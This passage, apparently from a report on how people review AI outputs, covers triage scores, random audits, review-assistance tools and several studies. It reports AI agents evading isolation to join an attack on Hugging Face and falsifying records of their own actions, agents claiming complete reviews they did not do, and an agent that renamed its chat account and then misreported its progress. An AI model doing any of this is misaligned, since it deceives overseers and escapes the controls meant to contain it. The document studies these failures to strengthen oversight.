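The curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. The first 28 reviews cover six faulty outputs, while going from 169 reviews to 319 adds only three. A single accuracy figure would not show this pattern. A tool that flagged nothing would be right about 98% of these outputs but have a recall of zero.

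The team with ten hours could review 155 outputs for 2.86 minutes each. When it chose them at random, it caught 1.35 of the 20 faults on average. If it reviews the 155 outputs with the highest scores instead, recall is 67% and it catches about 5.8. This assumes that reviewers are as likely to catch a flagged fault as any other in the outputs they check. If the tool mostly flags obvious faults, reviewers will catch a larger share of those, but they might have found many of them easily anyway. The best checking time may also change when a tool selects the outputs.

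### What a weak score can achieve

Even a score that says very little about each output can be useful if it is cheap enough to apply to many of them. Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, derives a limit on how useful. Someone screens K records cheaply and checks B of them thoroughly. A share p of the records is informative, meaning that a thorough check would reveal something about the question at hand. The gain in information is about

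I_ver × B × (p + c × √(JK/B)).

I_ver is the information gained from checking one informative record. J measures screening quality as the number of bits a record's score provides about whether the record is informative. The constant c (unrelated to orientation cost) is at most √(ln 2 / 2), or about 0.59. With c at that value, the formula gives an upper limit for any method of selecting records.

To apply this to review, we can treat faulty outputs as the informative records. The expression in brackets is then the hit rate, the share of reviewed outputs that are faulty. Random selection gives a hit rate of p, and the score can raise it by at most the square root.

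The theorem assumes that records are independent and alike, that the score is used only to decide which records to check, and that a check always reveals whether a record was informative (a review depth of 1). It also assumes that all reviewers share their results, so only the totals K and B matter.

Suppose people can review 100 outputs, 2% of outputs are faulty, and J is 0.0025 bits. The score is then very weak, because it removes less than a fiftieth of the 0.14 bits of uncertainty that a 2% fault rate leaves about whether a given output is faulty. With 1,000 outputs to screen, JK/B is 0.025, its square root is 0.158, and the limit on the hit rate is 0.02 + 0.59 × 0.158, or about 11%.

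| Outputs screened | Faulty outputs among them | Upper limit on hit rate | Hit rate with bell-shaped scores | Recall with bell-shaped scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 11% | 3.8% | 19% |
| 4,000 | 80 | 21% | 4.8% | 6% |
| 16,000 | 320 | 39% | 5.8% | 2% |

The last two columns show how loose the limit can be. They use bell curves, as in the earlier example, but faulty outputs score only 0.42 standard deviations higher, which corresponds to a J of 0.0025. You's approximation for weak scores gives slightly lower hit rates, 3.4% for 1,000 outputs and 3.9% for 4,000. The tool still roughly doubles the hit rate of random selection, but the rate remains far below 11% or 21%.

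This is because people review only the top of the ranking. Screening more outputs helps only if it raises the scores of the top 100, and extreme scores are very rare on a bell curve. The average score is 1.75 standard deviations above the mean in the top 10%, 2.34 in the top 2.5%, and still only 3.37 in the top 0.1%. This average grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of K/B. You describes the benefit of screening more records as logarithmic when scores are light-tailed in this way.

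Screening is far more useful when scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few outputs score far above the rest. For example, if the chance of a score above x falls as 1/x⁴, screening sixteen times as many outputs doubles the average score at the top. A tool might produce scores like this if some faults leave an unmistakable trace, such as a command that deletes a failing test. A team can check whether its scores are heavy-tailed by doubling the number of outputs it screens. If the best few candidates hardly improve, You advises, more screening is unlikely to be worth much.

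More faults can get through even as the hit rate rises. With bell-shaped scores, a person who reviews 100 of 1,000 outputs finds 3.8 faulty ones and misses 16, while a person who reviews 100 of 4,000 finds 4.8 and misses 75. The theorem suits someone who wants the most useful finds per check, such as a scientist looking for promising papers. Someone responsible for every fault benefits from extra outputs only if those outputs would have been produced anyway.

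The results also assume no adversary. You notes that people can craft records whose surface features look like those of true ones. Similarly, an AI agent that wanted to hide a fault would try to make its output score low. If faulty outputs scored lower than sound ones, reviewing the highest-scoring outputs would catch fewer faults than reviewing the same number chosen at random.

### Equally accurate systems can need different amounts of review

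How much of a system's work people must check depends on its accuracy and on whether some signal separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 agent systems using 750 clinical audit cases. In one type of case, the agent searches a patient's record, decides whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and states how confident it is. A rule then either accepts the verdict or sends the case to a clinician.

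Chatrath and colleagues use some of the cases to find the rule that needs the least clinician review to reach a chosen level of reliability. They then test that rule, unchanged, on cases they held back. Because clinicians see only finished verdicts, the researchers can compare rules by replaying saved runs. If people stepped in during a run, the agent might act differently afterwards, so each rule would need new runs or a simulation.

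On their own, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. For the systems to qualify at a reliability target of 76%, clinicians had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5. For every 1,000 cases, clinicians would review 96 fewer with Sonnet 5, despite its slightly lower accuracy.

Both shares are surprisingly high for such a small improvement. If clinicians corrected every wrong verdict they saw, reviewing a random 12% of cases would raise GPT-5.4's accuracy to 76%. To pass the test, a rule has to score far enough above the target on the held-back cases to support it statistically, which raises the share, and any allowance for clinicians' mistakes would raise it further. At 76% reliability, almost one case in four is still wrong. The comparison between the two systems is more useful than the percentages, though it covers only one kind of work.

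### Triage by stated confidence

*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) measures how useful a model's stated confidence is in the kind of document work financial firms do, such as extracting the terms of a fund or checking whether a balance matches a list of transactions. Four AI models did six tasks in three versions. In the plain version, they only did the task. In the governed version, they also had to cite a source and state their confidence for each item. In the verified version, they then reread and corrected their own work.

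A reviewer starts with the items that have the lowest stated confidence and stops once the remaining errors should make up no more than 1% of all items. Ahuja uses two methods, called oracle and operational, to calculate how much the reviewer has to read.

| Version | Items correct | Review needed (oracle) | Review needed (operational) | Combinations of model and task within the error limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
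| Plain | 96.2% | 37.5% | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Governed | 94.8% | 40.0% | 48.8% | 17 of 20 |
| Verified | 94.8% | 47.0% | 43.5% | 16 of 20 |

The oracle figure uses hindsight. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 items in order of confidence, lowest first, and the errors are at positions 3, 10, 22 and 60. If one error may remain, a reviewer who knows where the errors are can stop after 22 items. A real reviewer doesn't know where they are and has to choose a cut-off beforehand, so the oracle figure is a lower bound on the work needed to stay within the limit. For the operational figure, Ahuja sets the cut-off on half of the cases and applies it to the other half, much as a firm would set a cut-off in a pilot and then use it on new work.

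When a tool gives no confidence levels for its outputs, a reviewer has nothing to sort by and must read everything. Ahuja's claim that the oracle understates the work by about 2.7 times is based on this plain version. The gap is much smaller in the governed version, at 49% against 40%.

In the verified version, the operational figure is below the oracle figure, even though the oracle figure is a lower bound, because a cut-off set in advance can save work by letting through more errors than the limit allows. This happened in 4 of 20 combinations. Ahuja singles out the verified version for breaking the limit, although the governed version also broke it in three combinations.

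The models' stated confidence probably explains only part of the saving of about half. Given one correct and one wrong item, the governed version stated higher confidence in the correct one about 63% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. On summaries of real company filings, the average across versions was 52%, barely better than guessing. The models extracted fund terms without error, so a reviewer could safely skip that work regardless of the models' stated confidence.

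The calculation also seems to assume that reviewers correct every error they see. In the governed version, 5.2% of items were wrong. If people reviewed every item at a depth of 0.8, about 1.04% would still be wrong, so no cut-off would keep the tool within the limit. At a depth of 0.9, reviewers could stay within the limit, but they would have to read more items than perfect reviewers.

### How evaluators choose which transcripts to read

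Researchers who test AI agents have to choose which transcripts (step-by-step records of what each agent did) to read. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a set of 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. Many were longer than 10,000 words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need more than 4,000 hours to read 6,390 transcripts of 10,000 words each.

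*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others, to cover more of them. It suggests choosing transcripts at random or by features that may indicate a problem. A researcher might pick transcripts of different lengths, runs that only just passed or failed, and runs that hit a limit or produced error messages. A success in suspiciously few steps may mean the agent found an unintended shortcut. Solving hard tasks but failing easy ones may also indicate a problem.

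They also advise reading extra cases from rare but important categories, such as conversations about mental health crises. The results must then be weighted by how common each category is. Suppose 5% of conversations are about crises. A researcher reads 50 of these and 50 others, and finds ten faulty replies in the first group and one in the second. The raw fault rate is 11%, but the weighted rate is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 2%, or 2.9%.

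Software can search every transcript first, but a keyword search can miss relevant cases. Dubois and colleagues suspected that models were refusing parts of a security test, so they searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals, but manual reading turned up others that used different words. For more varied behaviour, the researchers suggest using an AI model as the scanner, with an "other" category for anything unexpected.

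METR, which evaluates AI systems, had to do this on a large scale. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises.

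To work out what had happened, the investigators had AI agents search all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive people, rather than relying on a random sample. The investigators also read many messages themselves, though METR does not say how many in its description of the method. They read parts of many transcripts too. The AI agents had picked out most of these parts, OpenAI researchers had suggested some, and others were chosen at random.

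Random sampling was important for checking whether the investigators had the right transcripts. OpenAI first gave them about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators then drew 100 random messages, of which 15 concerned the attack, and could trace only three of those 15 to an agent in the set. OpenAI later traced six of the 15, and estimated from a larger sample that the set contained roughly 30% of the activity, which is the recall of the first search. Nobody could have estimated that recall from the 285 transcripts alone.

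OpenAI then supplied a broader set of agents that had used the main message board. The investigators drew another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six more to a likely author. They could not trace the remaining message. This result supports METR's estimate that agents in the set produced over 95% of the activity on the board.

The AI searches were harder to check. An early search for deception missed that agents had falsified the records of some of their own actions. A later search for falsified records found 96 transcripts containing them, but it also missed cases that the investigators knew about. The agents that did the searching used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the incident, and METR could not rule out that the searching agents had presented a misleading picture.

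### Faults that the tool never flags

The main objection to triage is that people never review the faults that the tool cannot detect. Suppose a tool flags 100 outputs and reviewers find 12 faults among them. Recall is 60% if there are 20 faults in total and 10% if there are 120, but the reviewers' records would look the same in both cases.

Random selection also misses most faults when people review few outputs, but it misses different ones each day, whereas a tool can miss the same kind every time. Retraining the tool on the reviewers' verdicts may not help, because those verdicts cover only outputs that it already flags. Several automated checks can also miss the same fault. In Ahuja's study, one answer key was wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers while every automated check passed. The mistake was found only because a result looked implausible.

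A team can respond by reviewing some unflagged outputs at random. In the earlier example, the tool flags 155 outputs that contain 13.4 of the 20 faults, which leaves 6.6 faults among the other 845. Suppose the team uses 30 of its 600 minutes each day to review about eight unflagged outputs instead of the eight flagged outputs with the lowest scores. About 3% of the skipped outputs are faulty, compared with 0.8% of the unflagged ones. On average, the team catches about 0.08 fewer faults a day than the 5.8 it would otherwise catch, or one fewer every twelve days.

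The team gives up little, because it skips only the least suspicious of the flagged outputs, but what it learns is also limited. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of unflagged outputs are faulty, it would have to do about 690 of these reviews without finding a fault, which would take almost 90 days. In this example it would probably find a fault or two before then, because the true fault rate is so close to 1%.

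Random review is much better at revealing a large blind spot. Suppose an update to the agents introduces a fault that the tool always scores as safe, and 50 of the 845 unflagged outputs contain it each day. The team would never find the fault if it reviewed only flagged outputs. With random review at a depth of 0.44, it would find the first case after about five days on average, and within 15 days with 95% probability.

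Every unflagged output needs some chance of review. Sampling only outputs that score just below the threshold would save time and catch more faults, but it would not reveal the tool's worst blind spots, because faults that the tool fails entirely to recognize can have very low scores. The team should also mix the randomly sampled outputs in with the flagged ones without marking them. Reviewers who know that the tool has cleared an output will expect it to be sound, and the evidence on rare faults suggests that they would then miss more faults.

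Random review may also discourage faults that a tool cannot detect. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a system that earns extra reward for persuasive wrong answers and an auditor that checks some of its answers. Training favours correct answers if the chance of an audit, multiplied by the difference in reward between a correct answer and a caught error, exceeds that extra reward. If the difference is twenty times the extra reward, checking just over one answer in twenty is enough, provided the audits are accurate.

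In this model, however, the auditor has less reason to check as errors become rare, which then increases the system's incentive to produce them again. A team that drops random review after several months with few errors could make the same mistake. The model concerns systems still in training, since a system whose weights no longer change cannot adapt to the audit rate in this way.

### AI agents that overstate how much they have read

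A team can ask an AI agent to go through a whole set of files and report what needs attention, instead of scoring outputs one by one. If the agent never opens a file, the effect is the same as scoring it safe. Reviewers can allow for this only if they know the agent skipped the file.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested twelve models on five tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. They planted one to four defects in each set of files, which fit within each model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once). They counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool output. Even by this lenient measure, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

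| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and did not mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unread but claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the agent either falsely claimed a complete review or didn't say that its review was incomplete. The rate ranged from 59% to 96% across models. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed the most defects, but their reports gave people a reason to look further.

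Agents missed defects mainly because they did not read the relevant lines. They reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it, and 1.8% of the time when they had not. Comparisons between rows of the table are less clear, because reading and reporting both varied a good deal between tasks.

Telling agents to divide the work among subagents (other AI agents that each do part of it) increased the share of runs in which they opened every file. But in 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model, the agents did not disclose that they had not finished.

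These rates come from only five tasks. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to make thorough review demanding, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing on Claude Opus. Agents may well be more accurate about shorter or easier reviews.

A team can compare the list of files with the record of what the agent's tools returned, instead of relying on the agent's own account. Any file the agent did not open counts as unreviewed, and a person can read it or send the agent back to read it. Counting lines as well as files would be safer, since in 17.8% of the runs that opened every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. The check depends on accurate records, however. In the Hugging Face incident, about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained actions that agents had falsified, although all the cases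 it found were small tests.

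## Software that helps a person examine an output

An assistance tool helps a person review an output that someone has already selected. A summary, or a link to the relevant step of an agent's run, can help the reviewer understand the output sooner, which lowers the orientation cost c. Once checking has begun, a test to run, evidence from a web search, or a critique that lists possible mistakes can help the reviewer find a fault sooner.

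This second effect changes the detection curve. If finding a fault takes τ minutes on average, the simple curve is

d(t) = 1 − exp(−t/τ).

In the earlier example, τ was five minutes. A tool that halves τ lets a reviewer examine an output as deeply in five minutes as they previously could in ten.

### The ten-hour example with a tool

The team in that example had 600 minutes for 1,000 outputs with 20 faults among them, and needed one minute to get oriented in each output. On this curve, the rule for when to stop checking becomes

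exp(t/τ) − 1 − t/τ = c/τ.

The left side grows with t/τ, and depth depends only on t/τ, so the best depth increases with c/τ. A summary lowers c, which makes the best reviews shallower. A critique lowers τ, which makes the best reviews deeper, even though each one takes less time.

Suppose a summary cuts orientation from one minute to 15 seconds, and a critique halves the time it takes to find a fault.

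| Tool | Best checking time per output | Outputs reviewed | Depth | Faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.86 minutes | 155 | 0.44 | 1.35 |
| Summary | 1.5 minutes | 343 | 0.26 | 1.78 |
| Critique | 1.95 minutes | 203 | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| Both | 1.04 minutes | 465 | 0.34 | 3.17 |

With the summary, the team can expect to review more than twice as many outputs but find only about a quarter of the faults in them. With the critique, it can expect to review about a third more outputs and find more of the faults in them.

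The sizes of these improvements are invented, so the table does not show that critiques beat summaries in general. But in this example, even a summary that eliminated orientation time would let the team catch only 2.26 faults, hardly more than with the critique.

Summaries help even less when faults take a long time to find. If a reviewer has to find two clues one after the other, the best plan without a tool catches 0.65 faults. A summary that cuts orientation from one minute to 15 seconds raises this only to 0.70, because the whole review takes eleven minutes. Halving the time needed for each clue raises it to 1.19.

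All these figures hold only if the team changes its plan to suit the tool. If reviewers get the summary but still check 155 outputs for 2.86 minutes each, they finish almost two hours early and catch no more faults than before. The next table shows what else they could do with the time.

| Use of the time that the summary saves | Outputs reviewed | Checking time per output | Depth | Faults caught |
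|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other work | 155 | 2.86 minutes | 0.44 | 1.35 |
| Closer reading of the same outputs | 155 | 3.61 minutes | 0.51 | 1.60 |
| More outputs at the same depth | 193 | 2.86 minutes | 0.44 | 1.68 |
| Best plan | 343 | 1.5 minutes | 0.26 | 1.78 |

A summary can also make reviewers miss a fault by leaving it out or describing it as routine. If reviewers who rely on the summary miss 24% of the faults they would otherwise have found in the same time, the team is back to 1.35 faults even with the best plan.

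### Faster checking, but no more errors found

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which reviewers checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The agent leaves a trace, a record of its plan, its actions and screenshots of the pages it visited.

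In the first study, participants used the existing interface and found the trace long and repetitive. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common mistake, which happened six times, was that the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer.

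The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished run: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with statements linked to screenshots, and a specification of what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed, for instance that a museum member would not bring guests. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification, but they took longer with the specification, at 525 seconds per answer compared with about 390 for the other two. Each design was tested on different tasks, which may account for some of the difference.

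Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. Any summary that concentrates on the process has this weakness, because a reasonable process can still produce a wrong answer. For example, an agent might search the official site, open the price page and add up the prices, but read the wrong price.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the specification and linked each requirement to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the old interface and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong, and participants had a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

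| Measure | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when participants recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when participants accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The second row follows from the reported averages. Participants found the same number of errors with both interfaces, so depth was 54% for each. Correct judgments rose slightly because participants wrongly rejected two correct answers with the old interface and none with the new one.

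The new interface therefore made people more confident and perhaps faster, but did not help them find more errors. The 95% interval for the gain in speed includes zero, and the interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes it.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the check marks contributed to the false confidence. The interface put a green check mark next to each requirement that the agent had met according to its own trace, so false statements in the trace got check marks too. The researchers wrote these annotations by hand, and an AI that generated them might make further mistakes. The study may also have missed a real difference between the interfaces, because participants could browse the web freely and many did the task again themselves.

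The number of answers was fixed, so participants could not use the time they saved to review more of them. They did not use it to read more closely either, since the average time per answer fell and detection stayed the same. To show how reviewers divide saved time between reviewing more outputs and reading each one more closely, an experiment would have to give them a fixed number of minutes and more outputs than they could finish.

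### Evidence and verdicts in fact-checking

Larger experiments on fact-checking show more clearly which kinds of help improve people's judgment. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested people and an AI fact-checker on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Careful raters had already labelled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while people recruited online and working without help were right 75.1% of the time.

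The fact-checker was much less accurate on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, getting only 60.5% of them right, and people did better. Jain and colleagues wanted to leave such sentences to people, so they tested what help to give the raters. They divided the raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without the AI's help, and the others saw different parts of its work. The table shows how the main forms of help affected accuracy on the 280 sentences.

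| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict alone | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Worse |
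| Two AI reports arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Overall, raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% with search results and quotations. No other form of help produced a statistically significant improvement. Reports with reasoning and a verdict helped most when the AI was right but led to over-reliance when it was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out. Raters relied too much on the AI even though they had seen several warnings that its verdict and evidence could be misleading.

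Quotations may have avoided this problem because they can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. A rater who sees only the quotation, without the AI's argument and verdict, has to decide what it shows and can't simply agree with the AI.

The harm from wrong verdicts depends on which outputs people review. Raters shown quotations, reasoning and a verdict were about 15 percentage points more accurate on sentences that the AI had judged correctly. On the 280 uncertain sentences, a loss of about 22 points on those the AI had judged wrongly would cancel that gain. If the AI were right 87.7% of the time, as it was on the full set, the same gain would outweigh any possible loss. Help that works well on typical outputs can therefore fail on the uncertain ones that a triage tool sends to people.

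The four-point gain from quotations is not very secure. The study compared nine kinds of help with one baseline, and the p-value for quotations was 0.023, which is modest evidence for the best of nine. With practice, raters without help improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy across all sentences, and quotations no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain ones. In that later round, the full report with a verdict and confidence made raters significantly less accurate than no help.

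Practice may also explain part of the study's main result. Combined accuracy was 91.3% when several people rated each uncertain sentence with the help of quotations and the AI judged the rest, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no quotations. But the unassisted ratings came from the first round, and many of the raters who saw quotations could have taken part before. In the last round, combined accuracy with practised, unassisted raters was 90.3%, which leaves only one percentage point of the gain to attribute to the quotations.

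The raters worked for up to three hours with no fixed number of sentences to rate, so the design could show whether help led them to check more. However, the main results give one average speed for all ten groups, 14.2 ratings an hour. A later group that saw quotations completed 14.8 an hour, but most of the ten groups also had some form of help, so we can't tell much from this comparison about how much time quotations save.

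### Suggested answers on other tasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar gains in a wider range of work. Its 1,886 questions covered expert knowledge, facts, long documents and detecting deception. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model that newer models have since surpassed. The researchers tested two forms of help on 191 questions where the model had low confidence, and reported results for 122 of them.

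In one condition, people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, so people with this help beat it by the equivalent of less than one question in 122.

Most of the improvement came from questions the model had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. On questions the model had answered incorrectly, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The second figure matters more for a reviewer, whose job is to catch wrong outputs. If the AI is usually right, someone who agrees with it more often will look more accurate without getting any better at finding its mistakes.

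In the other condition, the model broke each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, left the rest to people and then combined the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long stories and articles, 18 points on very hard expert questions and 10 points on factual questions that required a search. The method failed on all three sets of deception questions. Xu and colleagues think this is because the smaller questions were about the topic of the conversation rather than whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

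Each part can look fine by itself, as with the agent that uploaded a file of passwords, and a tool that hands out the parts separately makes the fault harder to see. The 2026 overview *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* treats the choice of which tasks to break up as an open problem.

People answered a fixed list of questions in both conditions, so these results also do not show whether reviewers would use such help to check more outputs.

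### Critiques and invented problems

Unlike a verdict, a critique shows the reviewer where to look. If it points to line 40 of a program, the reviewer can read that line and decide whether there is a problem. This should help reviewers find errors faster without having to trust the critique much, as long as they do check.

CriticGPT, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 to critique AI-written code, is an early example. As Jain and colleagues summarise the results, it outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT on its own. A critic that lists more of the real problems also tends to hallucinate more false ones.

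When a critique reports problems that don't exist, the reviewer has to spend time ruling them out. In the ten-hour example, suppose the critique still halves the time needed to find a fault, but dismissing its false claims takes one minute per output, which affects the plan in the same way as an extra minute of orientation. The team should then check about 130 outputs for 2.6 minutes each, and it catches 1.69 faults instead of 2.20. If dismissing false claims took about 2.2 minutes per output, the critique would have no benefit.

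A critique can also narrow the reviewer's attention. If it mentions 60% of the faults and the reviewer checks only what it mentions, the other 40% will get through however long the review lasts. Reviewers can avoid this by reading the output before the critique, but that takes some of the time the critique was meant to save.

Duma and colleagues found that AI critiques have become common in code review on GitHub since 2024, often with no person reading them. In those cases, people review less, and the critiques no longer assist a human reviewer, so estimates of how much they help reviewers do not apply.

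### Knowing what to test

A test helps only if it exercises the part of the output that is wrong. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, which did not evaluate an assistance tool, 36 participants could run the code with their own inputs and ask the coding agent to check its work. The researchers traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks with a silent defect.

| Stage reached | Tasks |
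|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Understood what the evidence showed | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages. The largest drop was between the first and second rows. Many participants did extra but generic checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent whether the code was right.

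One task was to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might never reveal this, but a participant who thought to test a single charge followed by an equal refund could find the defect in seconds, because the balance should then be zero.

A tool that suggested a test for each requirement would address this directly. One that only made it easier to run more generic tests would probably add little except confidence. Even a good test helps only if the person reads the result correctly. In five of the 35 tasks where participants had evidence of the defect, they did not see what it meant.

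Better-targeted checks also seem to explain why participants improved during the session. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had performed. The share who did extra checking stayed at about 92%, but more of the checks in the second round concerned the task's requirements. Some of the improvement may come from practice with the interface or this kind of task.

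Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better sign of whether they had caught a defect than their confidence was. Sixteen people caught one of their two silent defects and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, in the task where they caught the defect. The ratings were not useful for comparing one person with another. A team that wants a warning sign could therefore ask reviewers whether they checked an output more or less thoroughly than usual, instead of how sure they are that it is correct.

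### Reports that link back to the transcript

A long agent run can take more time to understand than a reviewer has for the whole review. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents open-source software that turns a run's transcript into a report with a timeline. Some of the report comes straight from the log, such as how much text each step produced and when a person sent the agent a message. AI models supply the rest by dividing the run into phases and labelling the activity in each with categories the evaluators have defined. Reviewers can click on any label or event to see the part of the transcript it refers to.

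In the example, an agent had to carry out a machine-learning research project and write a paper. The agent made 554 tool calls and started 79 subagents, and together they generated almost 13 million tokens (short pieces of text). That is roughly ten million words, which would take about 650 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The report showed that the agents spent most of their effort on operational work and on writing the manuscript, with little sign that they had developed hypotheses for any sustained period. A reviewer could hardly have seen that from the finished paper.

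The links make a wrong label easy to correct. If the report labels a phase as data analysis, the reviewer can open the phase and see whether the agent analysed any data. With an ordinary summary, the reviewer would first have to find the right place among thousands of pages.

However, the demonstration does not compare reviewers who have these reports with reviewers who do not, so it does not show whether the reports help people find more faults, how much time they save, or what reviewers would do with that time. It also does not show whether reviewers would open the links. In the second study of Magentic-UI, several participants did not look at all the screenshots behind a piece of evidence, and some missed information but believed they had checked thoroughly.

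The labels may also be wrong. The software can ask one AI model several times, or ask several models, and report how often they agree. Pilditch and colleagues point out that agreement does not establish that a label is valid, which requires comparing it with a trusted human judgment. Models that misread a passage in the same way will agree on the wrong label. The labels for subagents describe what the main agent told each subagent to do, which may differ from what the subagent did.

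### Evidence of a mistake in the middle of a run

Some evidence suggests that pointing reviewers to the right step could help a great deal. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), an AI model read the full transcripts of 95 failed runs and recorded where each error began. The error typically began 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

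One of their examples shows how a summary could hide such a mistake. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. Instead of looking Alex up, it renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. From a summary based on the agent's own account, a reviewer would learn only that it had asked Alex and was still waiting, which sounds harmless. With a link to the step where the agent renamed the account, the reviewer would see the problem almost at once.

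The 72% is closer to an upper limit than a forecast of what such links would achieve. The AI annotator knew that every run had failed, which makes contradictions easier to spot. A tool used during normal work would not know whether a run had failed. Successful runs probably contain contradictory messages too, such as an error that the agent later corrects. Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so their figures do not show how many false leads a reviewer would have to follow for each real one. In the other 28% of runs, the transcript held no contradicting evidence, so a reviewer would have to check the agent's claims against an outside source.

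## Whether extent and depth remain complements with software support

Without software, reviewers catch F × e × d(t) faults on average, so another minute of checking per output catches more faults when the team reviews more outputs. This result requires that reviewers choose outputs at random, that their depth does not depend on extent, and that no other check catches the same faults.

The premises are doubtful even without software support. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), workshop participants overseeing an AI system that graded exams mostly began by trying to regrade every test. When they narrowed their effort, they triaged by hand, favouring extreme cases, such as tests with zero or full marks, because they expected the AI to do worse on those. Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees checked less closely when time was short, so they probably reviewed in less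 depth when they had more to review.

Software can undermine each premise further. An automated checker that runs alongside the reviewers catches some of the faults they would have caught. A triage tool replaces random selection. An assistance tool changes the depth of each review, and may change it more when reviewers are busy.

### A checker that runs on every output

Suppose an automated checker examines every output and catches a share a of the faults. Reviewers work separately from it and pick outputs at random, so they can add only the faults that the checker leaves. If people are as likely to find those faults as any others, the total caught is

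F × [a + (1 − a) × e × d(t)].

The value of another minute still rises with extent, at the rate F × (1 − a) × d′(t). Extent and depth therefore remain complements, but the effect is multiplied by 1 − a. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker found 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had inserted into scientific papers. In a batch with 20 faults, such a checker would catch 12. Doubling the extent of human review from a tenth to a fifth would then catch another 0.32 faults at a depth of 0.4 and another 0.64 at a depth of 0.8. Without the checker, the gains would be 0.8 and 1.6.

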